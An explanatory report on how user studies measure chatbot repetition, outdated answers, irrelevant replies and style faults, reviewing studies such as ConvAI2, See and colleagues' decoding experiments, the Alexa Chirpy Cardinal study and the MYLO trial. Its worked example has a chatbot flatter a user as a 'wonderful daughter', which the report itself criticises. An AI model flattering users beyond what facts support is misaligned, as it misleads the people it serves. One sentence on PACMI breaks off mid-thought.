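# User studies of AI chatbots: repetition, outdated answers and communication style

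## What user studies of chatbots measure

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary conversation. Some chatbots help a single company's customers with returns and refunds, while others, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take questions on almost anything. Users commonly complain that chatbots repeat themselves, give outdated information, miss the question or write in an irritating style. A user study collects data on people's experience with a chatbot, either by having them use it or by asking them about their own use.

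Researchers have not agreed on what user studies of chatbots should measure. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues reviewed 122 papers on chatbots that help people with tasks and counted 109 different qualities that the papers were meant to assess, from satisfaction to loyalty. Few of the papers defined the qualities they assessed, and different papers used the same word to mean different things. This report therefore needs to define some terms before presenting findings.

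A scripted chatbot, the simpler kind, picks from replies that a designer wrote in advance, based on the button the user presses or the request it recognises in the user's words. A generative chatbot composes each reply afresh using a language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage will continue. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose settings a computer adjusts using many examples. Generative chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies.

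A scripted chatbot gives the same reply to everyone who types the same thing, and a fault can be traced to a line that somebody wrote. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* that laboratory methods assume this consistency. With a generative chatbot, two participants in the same experiment may get different replies to the same message, and the researcher may mistake an unlucky reply for a flaw in the design. Some researchers fix the replies beforehand, and others have a hidden person play the chatbot. Both methods give researchers more control but make the chatbot somewhat less like the ones people actually use.

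A language model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing. Training a model on newer text can damage what it learned earlier, so companies mostly leave a model unchanged until the next release, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025). A newer model does not always have a later cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, and Anthropic lists the same month for its successor, Fable 5.2. Web search lets a chatbot get past its cutoff, provided that it does search and that the page it reads is up to date.

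### One conversation, four faults

Suppose that on Friday 27 November 2026 a woman called Ruth tells a chatbot that she wants to take her father, who cannot manage stairs, to the town museum on Sunday, and asks when it opens. The chatbot says ten, although the museum moved its Sunday opening to noon in September, and adds, "The museum is on Mill Street, next to the old post office." Ruth asks whether there is a lift. The chatbot tells her that the building was once a grain store and repeats the sentence about Mill Street. Ruth writes, "I asked about the lift." The chatbot calls her a wonderful daughter, confirms that there is a lift beside the cloakroom, lists nine tips for outings with older relatives, and gives the museum's location a third time. The conversation has six turns, a turn being one message from either side.

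The Mill Street sentence is a literal repetition, meaning that the chatbot reuses the same words, which a program can count. Perceived repetition is the user's feeling that the chatbot is going in circles, whether or not any words recur. Ruth may well have that feeling because she had to ask about the lift twice. *DIAL* (2025) separates the two in its codebook (a list of labels with rules for applying them). One label is for a question or statement nearly identical to an earlier one. Another is for a conversation that goes in circles, and it applies only if the user shows clear frustration. Repetition is not always a fault. If Ruth had asked for the address again, she would have wanted the same sentence.

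"It opens at ten" is an outdated answer, one that was once correct and no longer is on the day the chatbot gives it. The same words can be harmless in another setting. *PACMI* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, counts an old fact as a fault only *PACMI* (2026)

An answer is outdated only when it presents an old fact as current. "Until September it opened at ten" gives the old opening time as history, so it would be true and even useful.

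An observer may struggle to tell an outdated answer from one that was never right. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search services, therefore also requests a control answer, and counts the tested answer as stale only if the control matches the current page and the tested answer does not.

The grain store answer is irrelevant because it does not address what Ruth asked. Other definitions would classify it differently. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) uses separate labels for replies that ignore what the user just said and replies that interrupt the topic with unrelated information. The grain store answer fits the first label better, since the conversation was already about the museum.

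The last reply answers the question but has a style problem, meaning a fault in how the chatbot writes. Style problems include excess length, unwanted lists, lecturing, stock phrases and flattery, which means agreeing with or praising the user beyond what the facts support. Ruth's chatbot flatters her by calling her a wonderful daughter, because it has no grounds for saying so. Researchers also differ on what counts as a style problem. For example, *ChatChecker* (2025) classes lack of brevity as an efficiency problem, alongside redundancy.

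### Four quantities that come apart

The fault rate is the share of chatbot turns that contain a given fault. The complaint rate is the share of turns, conversations or users with a complaint about that fault, and it depends on which of the three is counted. Ruth complained after one of the three chatbot turns in her only conversation, so her complaint rate is one third by turn and 100% by conversation. Severity is how much a fault bothers the users who encounter it, regardless of how often it occurs. Overall satisfaction is how satisfied the user is with the whole conversation or with the chatbot as a whole.

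| Fault | Chatbot turns with the fault | Ruth's complaints | Severity for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street sentence repeated | 2 of 3 | 0 | Slight: she skims past it |
| Outdated opening time | 1 of 3 | 0 | High, but only from Sunday |
| Grain store instead of lift | 1 of 3 | 1 | Moderate: she has to ask again |
| Praise and nine tips | 1 of 3 | 0 | Slight |

User studies can measure a chatbot's faults, users' complaints, their ratings or what happens after they act on its answers, and these measures can lead to different conclusions about the same conversation. In Ruth's case, a researcher who counted faults would tell the chatbot's makers to work on repetition, while one who collected complaints would tell them to work on the irrelevant reply. Ruth rated the conversation four out of five on Friday because she had both her answers within a few minutes. If a researcher phoned her on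 Sunday evening, after she and her father had stood outside for two hours, she would talk mostly about the wrong opening time. Each of these measures is valid, but reporting a complaint rate as a fault rate is misleading because users often do not mention the faults they meet.

Satisfaction is the most loosely defined of the four measures. It depends on what the user wanted and found useful, and Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Fluent Responses* that it need not match the quality of the replies. It also depends on what the user is judging. Braggaar and colleagues describe a hypothetical customer who wants to return some shoes. The chatbot fails to understand and passes the customer to a human employee, who solves the problem. The customer may be satisfied with the conversation but think poorly of the chatbot, so Braggaar and colleagues advise asking about the two separately.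 They also note that a chatbot that does well on most days but breaks down completely on a few may have a good mean score and still be unreliable.

### Kinds of study

In a controlled study, researchers recruit people to chat with one or more chatbots and question them afterwards. Participants used to come to a laboratory, but many are now crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Because the researchers decide who uses which chatbot, they can attribute differences in ratings to the chatbots if they vary the order, hide which system is which and change one thing at a time. But participants rarely need the chatbot's answers. Finch and colleagues had students hold conversations of at least 30 turns on any topic, so a student who was told the wrong opening hours for a museum would not have gone there and found it closed. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) note in *Survey on Evaluation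 Methods for Dialogue Systems* that the laboratory is artificial and that crowdworkers' behaviour varies greatly.

Questionnaires can measure how severe a problem was and how satisfied the user was, which cannot be judged reliably from the text of a conversation. Their weakness is that questions can be poorly worded. One questionnaire that Braggaar and colleagues came across had users rate how "relevant/correct" an answer was, and Ruth could not have rated the opening time this way because it was relevant but wrong. Braggaar and colleagues recommend measuring satisfaction with several questions, since a person can be happy with the information but unhappy with the wait. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) observes that even good questions about a whole conversation cannot show which turn caused the problem.

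To learn why people gave a score, researchers interview them or have them think aloud while they chat. Ruth could explain in an interview that she skims past addresses and that the praise made her wince. A dozen such accounts can reveal a fault that nobody had thought to ask about in a questionnaire, but they cannot establish how common it is, and people cannot put all their thoughts into words.

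Field studies follow people through their ordinary use of a chatbot, sometimes for weeks. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, combines opening interviews with 18 people, diaries, optional chat logs, group discussions and closing interviews with 8. Field studies can catch problems that a single session misses, such as a phrase that is charming at first but irritating by the third week, or an outdated answer that is noticed only when someone acts on it. But researchers have less control, because participants ask different things on different days, the company may change the chatbot halfway through, and those who stay to the end may be the people the chatbot suited.

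Complaints collected from reviews, forum posts and feedback buttons come from people who had a real need and were disappointed. These collections can't show how common a problem is, because they leave out the total number of users and anyone who didn't mind enough to complain. A thousand posts about repetition might come from a user base of a thousand or a hundred million. Volunteered ratings have a similar bias, since people tend to leave them after very good or very bad experiences, as *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) notes. Feedback buttons also go mostly unused, so *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) looks for signs of satisfaction in what users type next.

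Conversation logs, the stored text of what both sides wrote, include the total number of messages, so they are the best source for the rate of literal repetition. They are a poor source for nearly everything the user thinks or feels. In *Measure only what is measurable*, van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers too often assume that the text reveals the user's opinion. If a chatbot works by buttons alone, its log contains hardly anything about how the user felt. In some company statistics, a customer who gives up and closes the window looks the same as one who did not need a human employee.

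### Ratings, labels and margins of error

A user rating comes from the person who had the conversation, while an observer label comes from someone who only read it afterwards. Researchers sometimes tell observers to put themselves in the user's place, as in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), but these observers still don't know what the user knows about events outside the conversation.

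A Likert scale measures how much a person agrees with a statement, commonly from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Many chatbot researchers use the name loosely for any rating from 1 to 5.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two conversations or replies and chooses the better one. For example, *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) uses the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" According to *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), choosing is easier than scoring because the judge doesn't have to apply the same standard to every conversation. However, different methods can lead to different conclusions about which chatbot is better.

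Inter-rater agreement is how often two people who label the same text give the same label, beyond what chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when a fault is rare. Suppose two observers each mark 10 of 100 replies as irrelevant and agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would have them agree on about 82, so they reached 8 of the 18 possible agreements beyond chance. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, is therefore 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

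A confidence interval is a range around a measured number that accounts for chance in sampling. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. For example, if 60 of 200 randomly chosen conversations contain a repeated sentence, the rate is 30% and the interval runs from roughly 24% to 36%. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling, so it does not widen if all the participants are students or if the observers used a bad definition.

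## Repetition in the first neural chatbots, 2018 to 2021

In the late 2010s, researchers who built generative chatbots for small talk mostly trained them to predict the next word in conversations between people. They expected a model that predicted better to converse better too. They tracked progress with a number called perplexity. Take a reply that a person really wrote, m words long, and let the model give each word in turn a probability, p₁ to pₘ. The model's perplexity is

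exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ) / m ).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers could compute perplexity for any model without paying people to chat with it.

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues trained many versions of Meena, a Google chatbot. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and a version's score was the average of the two percentages. Versions with lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text better, scored higher, and a straight line accounted for 93% of the variation. The best version trained by prediction alone scored 72% and people scored 86%. The Google team thought that better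 prediction might close the gap.

Two studies led by Abigail See of Stanford University did most to change that view, although a contest had already shaken it.

### The best predictor loses a contest

ConvAI2 was a public contest for small-talk chatbots in 2018. It used the set-up from *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), in which two paid strangers each received a few lines about an invented character and chatted in that role to get to know each other. To test a chatbot, the researchers put it in place of one stranger without telling the other.

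*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of a chatbot competition with 23 entries. The organisers first ranked the entries by three automatic scores: perplexity, how often a model picked the real next reply out of twenty candidates, and F1, which measured how many words a chatbot's reply shared with the real one. A team from the company Hugging Face won on all three, with a perplexity of 16.28 against 29.01 for the next best entry.

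Crowdworkers then held about 100 short conversations with each of the leading chatbots and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4. A chatbot called Lost in Conversation scored 3.11 and Hugging Face's scored 2.68, although Hugging Face's had picked the real next reply 81% of the time and Lost in Conversation only 17%. Human partners scored 3.48. Two of the organisers reread a sample of the conversations without knowing which chatbot was which, and noted that Hugging Face's asked too many questions. It had begun a reply with a word like "what" or "how" 107 times in 100 conversations, compared with 12 times for people.

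F1 was an even worse metric. The organisers found that a chatbot that answered every message with "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored 19.6, just above the 19.5 of Hugging Face's chatbot.

Perplexity could miss a fault like repetition because researchers compute it on conversations between two people. The model predicts a person's next words, so it never has to continue a conversation that contains its own earlier replies. The score also doesn't depend on how the chatbot later turns its probabilities into a sentence, and much of the repetition came from that step.

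### Counting repeated words

The simplest measure of literal repetition is the share of words, word pairs or three-word sequences in a reply that have occurred earlier. Researchers call these n-grams, where n is the number of words. Some also count how often a chatbot gives the same complete reply in different conversations, or look for long word sequences that two replies share.

Dinan and colleagues made several of these counts and found no clear link between them and enjoyment. Lost in Conversation won the contest although it repeated three-word runs more than four times as often as Hugging Face's chatbot. The ADAPT Centre's chatbot came last and almost never gave the same reply twice.

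They suspected that the counts missed subtler repeats. One chatbot said "i like watching horror" and then "i love watching scary movies". Any listener would notice the repetition, but the two sentences share no word pairs. The counts can also include harmless overlap. A chatbot that asks "Do you like sport?" and later "Do you like music?" has reused two of the three word pairs in its second question without meaningfully repeating itself. People reuse pairs like "do you" constantly, so a chatbot's count means little unless it is compared with the same count for people.

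Another reason the contest could not settle how repetition affects a conversation was that the entries differed in their training data, design and way of choosing words, and many teams had already blocked the crudest repeats. To isolate that effect, researchers needed to take one chatbot and change only how much it repeated itself.

### Penalising a repeated word pair

In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and then on conversations like those in ConvAI2. Its automatic scores, including a perplexity of 26.83, would have placed it fourth of 26 in the ConvAI2 contest. It wrote its replies by beam search, which repeatedly extends the 20 most probable unfinished replies with every possible next word and keeps the 20 most probable results.

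They separated three types of repetition and measured each as the share of word pairs that had occurred before.

| Type | Where the word pair occurred before | Chatbot with beam search | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | In one of the speaker's own earlier turns | 46.85% | 4.65% |
| Internal | Earlier in the same reply | 0.32% | 0.38% |
| Partner | In something the other speaker said | 12.90% | 5.10% |

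Although this chatbot was a good predictor, nearly half of the word pairs it produced had already appeared in its earlier replies. Beam search avoided repetition within a single reply. When the chatbot instead chose the most probable word at every step, the rate of repetition within a reply rose to 8.08%.

To bring the rates down, See and colleagues used weighted decoding. It leaves the trained model as it is and changes only how the chatbot picks words. Each time the chatbot considers adding a word w to an unfinished reply, it computes

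new score = score so far + log P(w) + λ₁f₁(w) + λ₂f₂(w) + …

Here P(w) is the probability that the model gives to w at this point. Each feature f equals 1 if the word has some property and 0 if it does not, and each λ is a weight that the researchers choose. A negative weight makes words with that property less likely. Five features dealt with repetition. Three checked whether w would complete a word pair from the chatbot's earlier turns, from the same reply or from the partner's turns. The other two checked whether w was a content word (not a word like "the" or "of") that the chatbot had already used, one in its earlier turns and the other in the same reply.

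Suppose the chatbot has said "I love music" and is now writing a reply that begins "At weekends I". The model gives "love" a probability of 0.5 and "play" a probability of 0.1. Adding "love" would repeat the pair "I love", so the feature for earlier turns is 1. A weight of −0.5 lowers the score for "love" from log 0.5, or −0.69, to −1.19. This is still higher than the score for "play", which is log 0.1, or −2.30, so the chatbot repeats itself. A weight of −3.5 lowers the score for "love" to −4.19, so the chatbot chooses "play". The heavier weight divides the chance of a repeated pair by about 33.

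Setting the weight to minus infinity means the chatbot never produces the pair. Engineers call this n-gram blocking. *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018) describes the usual form, in which the chatbot discards any unfinished reply that contains the same sequence of words twice.

See and colleagues also tried to teach the model to repeat itself less by labelling each training example with how much repetition it contained. This failed because people repeat themselves too rarely for the model to learn what the label meant.

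### What the crowdworkers thought

The researchers tested 28 configurations of the chatbot, each with over 100 crowdworkers. Each worker chatted for six turns and then answered eight questions, on repetition, interest, sense, fluency, listening, curiosity about the worker, humanness and enjoyment. The repetition question, "How repetitive was this user?", had three possible answers, ranging from "Repeated themselves over and over" to "Always said something new", and the other questions had four. For comparison, a separate group of workers talked to each other. The researchers adjusted the scores statistically for workers who marked everyone generously or harshly.

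The table shows how scores changed as the penalty for reusing word pairs from earlier turns increased. Higher scores are better, and each has an uncertainty of about 0.1.

| Weight on repeated pairs | Pairs repeated from earlier turns | Avoiding repetition (1 to 3) | Enjoyment (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.85% | 2.08 | 2.29 |
| −0.5 | 19.70% | 2.62 | 2.54 |
| −1.25 | 4.62% | 2.78 | 2.82 |
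| −3.5 | 0.75% | 2.83 | 2.93 |
| Minus infinity | 0.00% | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Human partners | 4.65% | 2.79 | 3.04 |

The first five rows describe the same trained model, with the same perplexity. See and colleagues closed about 85% of the gap in enjoyment between the chatbot and a human partner by changing only how the chatbot picked its words. Because nothing else varied, this is much better evidence than the contest could give. Most of the gain came by the time the chatbot repeated itself about as often as people do. The differences among the three heaviest penalties are too small to tell whether workers wanted even less repetition than that. The repetition rates come from replies to a fixed set of stored conversations, while the ratings come from live ones, so the table can't show how much repetition each worker saw.

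Workers were not fooled, however. The score for humanness rose only from 1.71 to 2.43 with the −3.5 penalty, while human partners got 3.35.

The researchers discovered by accident that copying the partner's words also affected ratings. For a later experiment, they had to stop the chatbot from reusing its partner's word pairs because it would otherwise have repeated the partner's last message. This version scored 2.97 for enjoyment and 2.62 for humanness, compared with 2.82 and 2.40 for their standard repetition-controlled version. By then, they had built most of the other configurations on the standard version.

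### More questions, and replies that stick to the point

After addressing repetition, See and colleagues varied three other chatbot habits. One was how often it asked questions. They trained the model to do this at a set rate, counting any reply with a question mark. People in the training conversations asked questions in 28.8% of their replies, while the chatbot that workers enjoyed most did so in 65.7%.

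This result is weaker than it looks because enjoyment varied little with the rate of questions. It was 2.84 when the chatbot asked almost no questions, 2.99 when it asked them in 65.7% of its replies, and 2.74 when it asked one in nearly every reply. The highest score among 28 configurations is also usually due partly to luck. The preferred rate depended on what the workers were asked to judge, and they thought the chatbot listened best when it asked questions in 48.9% of its replies. Only 11.9% of those who talked to the version with a question in almost every reply said it asked too many. However, they had been told to get to know their partner, and See and colleagues warn that people in ordinary social conversation may be less patient.

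The penalty on repeated word pairs also made the chatbot ask fewer questions, because questions begin with the same few pairs, such as "do you" and "what is". When the researchers set the chatbot to always ask a question, it did so only 79.67% of the time. Relaxing the penalty raised this to 99.54%.

See and colleagues also tried to make replies more relevant by rewarding words related to the partner's last message. They measured relatedness with embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings. When asked "Do you go get coffee often", the original chatbot replied "I do, when I am not playing the piano." With a moderate reward it replied "I do, usually at starbucks", and with a large one it listed kinds of coffee.

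After reading 100 examples themselves, the researchers expected the moderate setting to do well, because the chatbot ignored its partner less often. But workers rated it 3.13 for listening, against 3.21 with no reward, and 3.41 for making sense, against 3.70. The researchers suggest that the more relevant chatbot took more risks with unusual words, and that workers forgive a bland reply that misses the point more easily than a slightly nonsensical one. Similar vocabulary is also a poor measure of relevance. If someone asks whether there is a lift, a reply full of words about lifts and stairs may still not answer the question.

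Workers who chatted with a version that favoured rarer words gave it 2.94 for interest, hardly above the 2.84 for the version it was built on. The effect was clearer when other workers read a conversation from each and chose the more interesting speaker, as 75.5% chose the one with rarer words. See and colleagues suspect that the workers who had just finished a chat were rating how interesting the task was.

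### Larger models still repeated themselves

Researchers still trusted perplexity after this study, as the Meena paper of the following year shows. But Adiwardana and colleagues also reported that about a third of conversations with the version trained by prediction alone contained a repeated turn towards the end. In one chat, chosen as an especially bad case, Meena said five times that it would love to go to Japan, including once in reply to "are you lying to me?" They added a rule that discarded any candidate reply sharing a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. Meena's score rose from 74% to 79%, though the final version also had a new filter for offensive replies, which may have contributed.

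That five-point gain, with no change in perplexity, can be consistent with the 93% correlation because all the versions in the correlation used the same method to choose words. When the method is fixed, versions that predict better tend to score higher, but changing the method can also change the score.

In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), Roller, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook had judges choose between pairs of conversations with models of up to 9.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). When one model had to write at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply, judges preferred it to the same model without that minimum in 83% of comparisons. They also preferred a model with 2.7 billion parameters to one with 9.4 billion 56% of the time, although the larger model had lower perplexity, meaning it was better at predicting text.

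On repetition, however, their result seems to contradict See and colleagues. Judges preferred the version that could not reuse three-word sequences by 59% to 41%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most likely reason is that the stronger model had less repetition to remove. The method was also less sensitive, because the judges read conversations the chatbot had held with itself instead of talking to it themselves.

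Blocking repeated three-word sequences also left what Roller and colleagues call nontrivial repetition. If a person mentioned having a dog and walking it, the chatbot tended to say that it also had a dog and loved walking it. The researchers doubted that their ratings would penalise this, and it may even be pleasant in a 14-turn chat. Chats of that length could not show how tiresome the same habits would become over weeks, or how often the chatbot used the same phrases with everyone.

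### Complaints from Alexa customers

*Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021) studied people who, unlike crowdworkers, were not paid to finish a bad conversation. Between December 2019 and June 2020, customers in the United States could say "let's chat" to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and talk to one of the chatbots competing in the Alexa Prize. Half of the conversations with one of these chatbots, Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, ended within 2 minutes and 16 seconds.

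Chirpy Cardinal combined scripted and generative parts. See and Manning studied a generative part that asked users about topics such as their plans, food and family. It used GPT-2-medium, an OpenAI language model, to draft 20 candidates for every reply. A filter removed any candidate that reused a three-word sequence, and the program chose the longest remaining candidate that contained a question. The researchers collected 393,841 examples, each containing the conversation so far, the chatbot's message and the user's answer.

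To find errors, one member of the team read 100 randomly chosen examples with the user's answer hidden. The seven kinds of error were repeating itself, asking for information the user had already given, being unclear, reacting to something nobody had said, ignoring the user, making a strange assumption and being insulting. A message counted as repetitive if its main content had come up in an earlier message by the chatbot, even in different words. For example, "What are your plans today?" followed by "What will you do?" was a repetition, although the filter would have allowed the second question because the two share no three-word sequence.

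The team separately sorted users' expressions of dissatisfaction into eight kinds, such as asking what the chatbot meant, criticising it, objecting to a private question, asking to stop or complaining about repetition ("you already said that"). A program estimated how common each kind was across the whole collection. It looked for set phrases and otherwise compared the user's answer with the most similar ones in a set of 3,240 that a person had labelled.

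Of the 100 sampled messages, 53 contained an error. Users expressed dissatisfaction immediately after only 8 of those 53, or 15% (95% confidence interval about 8% to 27%). According to a summary of the work by the Stanford AI Lab, many users carried on, and some explained everyday things to the chatbot, including one who told it what cleaning a room involves.

### Why so few people complained about repetition

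The gap between fault rate and complaint rate was widest for repetition. The chatbot repeated itself in 6 of the 100 sampled messages, while users complained of repetition after an estimated 0.03% of messages, so the fault was about 200 times as common as the complaint. This ratio is very rough, because another sample could easily have had 3 or 12 repetitive messages, and the program used to detect complaints was among the weakest at spotting this kind. Even if it missed nine in ten of these complaints, the fault would still have been about 20 times as common.

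Users rarely complained about repetition, but See and Manning found that it was the error they tolerated least. They compared the 100 random examples with 100 examples of each kind of dissatisfaction to see which errors made each reaction more likely when the other errors stayed the same. Repetition significantly raised the likelihood of six of the eight kinds of dissatisfaction, and no other error did so for more than two. After a repetitive message, the odds that the user would ask to stop were 3.8 times as high, and the odds of an offensive reply were 5.1 times as high. Users tired of repetition usually changed the subject, swore or left, and did not explain why.

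In 28% of the examples where users complained of repetition, the annotator had marked no error of any kind in the chatbot's message. See and Manning think these users may have been referring to something in another part of the conversation, or to something a different chatbot in the competition had told them. If so, the repetition was not in the text the annotator read.

See and Manning also trained a model to predict, from the conversation and the chatbot's next message, whether the user would be dissatisfied. Its predictions correlated with seven of the eight kinds of dissatisfaction, all except complaints about repetition. When the researchers used the model to choose among candidate replies, a judge preferred its choice to a random candidate in 46.3% of 270 cases and the random one in 35.6%, so the complaints held some useful information about quality. But the model had mostly learned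 to recognise users who were already annoyed, and across different conversations its predictions did not correlate with the chatbot's errors.

### How far to trust the two studies

Unlike the crowdworker study, the Alexa study relied on the people who built the chatbot to judge it, because privacy restrictions allowed only members of the competing team to read the conversations. One person did most of the judging, and a second labelled 122 examples. Inter-rater agreement was 0.62 for repetition, the highest for any of the chatbot's errors, but only 0.45 for whether there was any error at all and 0.17 for strange assumptions. The figure of 53 in 100 therefore depends a good deal on who did the labelling, while the repetition labels are more reliable.

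The chatbot also had to work from speech. In 22 of the 100 examples, the annotator could not make out what the user meant because of background noise, hesitation or speech recognition errors. In 12, the user was already dissatisfied. After removing the examples with either problem, 46.4% of the remaining 69 messages still contained an error, so noise explains only part of the errors. See and Manning list repetition among the errors that unclear speech causes. Their statistical test shows a clear link for two other errors, unclear messages and reactions to things nobody had said, but not for repetition. The sample had only six repetitive messages, too few to establish whether unclear speech causes repetition.

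Finally, they looked only at the user's next answer. A user who didn't complain may have missed the error, not minded it, or let it pass and left two turns later. Users who had been dissatisfied earlier were, however, more likely to criticize the chatbot or ask to stop later.

See and colleagues' crowdworkers gave explicit ratings, which fills that gap, but they were paid strangers playing invented characters in a chat that lasted a few minutes. They didn't need anything from the chatbot and had no time to grow tired of it. This probably matters most for the finding on questions. Chirpy Cardinal asked a question at almost every turn, and the Stanford AI Lab reports that users made complaints such as "you ask too many questions". The finding on repetition seems more reliable, since the crowdworkers gave lower ratings for it and Chirpy Cardinal's users responded to it by leaving.

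### After the models

The models in these studies are obsolete. GPT-2-medium was already far smaller than the largest language models when See and Manning published, and they expected a chatbot built on one of the largest to make very different errors. The figures of 46.85% of word pairs and 53 errors in 100 messages are therefore not reliable estimates of how often an assistant of 2026 repeats itself or makes errors.

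Other findings depend on how people behave or how the measures work, so they still apply to better models. Complaints will undercount faults in any chatbot, but researchers have to measure the size of the gap for each one. Counting word pairs will miss paraphrases. To learn how a chatbot's habit affects people, researchers still have to change only that habit and ask users.

*PsyAgent* (2026), on giving chatbots humanlike characters, uses newer language models such as Llama 3.1 but still reports the older metrics, perplexity and F1, on the ConvAI2 conversations. Its best F1 is 0.163. Dinan and colleagues' nonsense sentence scored 0.205 on the same conversations, although the two teams may have counted words slightly differently.

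## Repetition over days and weeks of use

Most people in Abigail See's two studies chatted for only a few minutes. Other chatbots, such as those that help with low mood, sleep or exercise, depend on people coming back and may talk to the same person every day for weeks.

Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most mental health chatbots were scripted, and they seemed to become repetitive because regular users would get through all the lines. Language models seemed likely to solve this problem because they can always write new lines.

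### Scripted chatbots

For *Evaluating and Informing the Design of Chatbots* (2018), Jain, Kumar and colleagues asked 16 people who had never used a chatbot to spend at least three to five minutes a day with each of eight chatbots on Facebook Messenger. They interviewed everyone after three days, by which time the participants and the chatbots had exchanged 9,968 messages.

A chatbot for the video game Call of Duty annoyed most participants because it was "completely scripted" and carried on with its story whatever they typed. They gave it 2.4 out of 5 overall. Their favourite was Pandorabots, a chatbot for small talk, which scored 3.9. They praised it and a weather chatbot for humour and "highly diverse responses". Variety was probably only part of the appeal, since Pandorabots was also much better at responding to what people wrote. Participants also had only three days, which is little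 time to see everything in even a small script.

People use mental health chatbots for longer. Woebot, which had its first randomised trial in 2017, messaged users every day or two and took them through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. *Perceptions and Opinions of Patients About Mental Health Chatbots* (Abd-Alrazaq, Alajlani and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 37 studies of what users thought of such chatbots, 32 of which used chatbots that followed rules or decision trees. Users found the replies repetitive in seven studies, and in one of these they said the repetition made the chatbot seem less real.

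Seven out of 37 is not a complaint rate, because the studies used different questions. The count treats studies with no question about repetition the same as studies where participants were asked about it and didn't complain. Most of the studies were also small (24 had 50 participants or fewer).

If the trouble is a shortage of lines, an obvious remedy is to write more. Edalat, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-initiated humour protocol*, did this for a chatbot that teaches people to laugh at everyday setbacks. They avoided language models for fear of harmful or invented replies. Instead, they wrote 122 basic replies and had 121 crowdworkers and volunteers reword them, which produced 2,507 replies and at least 12 for every step of a conversation. A program then chose among the candidates. When the user seemed to be in a good mood, it picked the reply with the highest value of

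0.1 × empathy + 0.4 × humour + fluency + 6 × novelty,

where novelty measures how new the reply would be to the conversation.

Of the 32 people who started the eight-week course, 27 finished it. Participants had the chatbot for the last six weeks. Most agreed that it was humorous and easy to use, but only slightly more than half found it engaging. Some phrases came to seem repetitive over the weeks, and users often complained that the conversations followed a rigid course.

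Someone who opens a chatbot every day for six weeks sees its greeting 42 times. If the greeting has 12 versions, they will see at least one of them at least four times. Rewording also leaves the order of the steps unchanged, so a user may recognise the conversation even when every sentence is new.

### MYLO and the rule against repeated questions

Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, tested MYLO (Manage Your Life Online), a scripted chatbot programmed to wait at least 20 exchanges before asking the same question again. MYLO imitates a therapist who helps people explore a problem by asking about it and gives no advice. It looks for key terms in the user's latest message and picks a matching question, favouring those that earlier users rated well. If a user writes that they feel nervous, for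 example, MYLO might ask what they do when they feel nervous.

Researchers recruited 24 people aged 16 to 24 in Western Australia who had experienced anxiety or depression. Participants had access to the chatbot MYLO for four weeks in late 2023 and filled in a survey each week. Twenty-two of them held 90 conversations in total, rating 14 helpful and 37 unhelpful. In interviews with the 13 people who stayed to the end, the problem reported most was repetition.

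The rule should have prevented nearly all word-for-word repetition of questions within a conversation. In 80 of the 90 conversations, the user sent no more than 20 messages, too few for MYLO to ask the same question twice. Users still felt that they were going in circles, because some questions were worded differently but too similar in meaning, and others asked about something the user had already explained. One 17-year-old recalled thinking, "I just told that".

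This happened because, apart from the rule itself, MYLO used nothing from before the latest message. Suppose a user writes that she has fallen out with her sister over money, and a few messages later that she feels awful. MYLO might then ask what is making her feel awful. A count of repeated word pairs would not flag this question, because MYLO has never asked it before, but the user has to give the same answer again. Perceived repetition therefore includes what a chatbot makes its users repeat, which no count of the chatbot's own words can detect.

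The researchers could not check how often MYLO actually repeated questions, because only four of the 24 participants agreed to share their conversations.

An earlier two-week trial of MYLO, which ended in late 2022 just before ChatGPT came out, had also found repetition to be the biggest problem. In the second trial, six of the 13 people interviewed compared MYLO with chatbots like ChatGPT, and some wanted it to remember everything they had said. Participants rated MYLO's unhelpful effects at 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, up from 1.76 in the first trial, although the developers had improved the chatbot in between and its usability score had hardly changed. Wrightson-Hester and colleagues suggest that people had come to expect more. This is plausible but unproven, because the second trial was also twice as long and had different participants.

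### Chatbots built on language models

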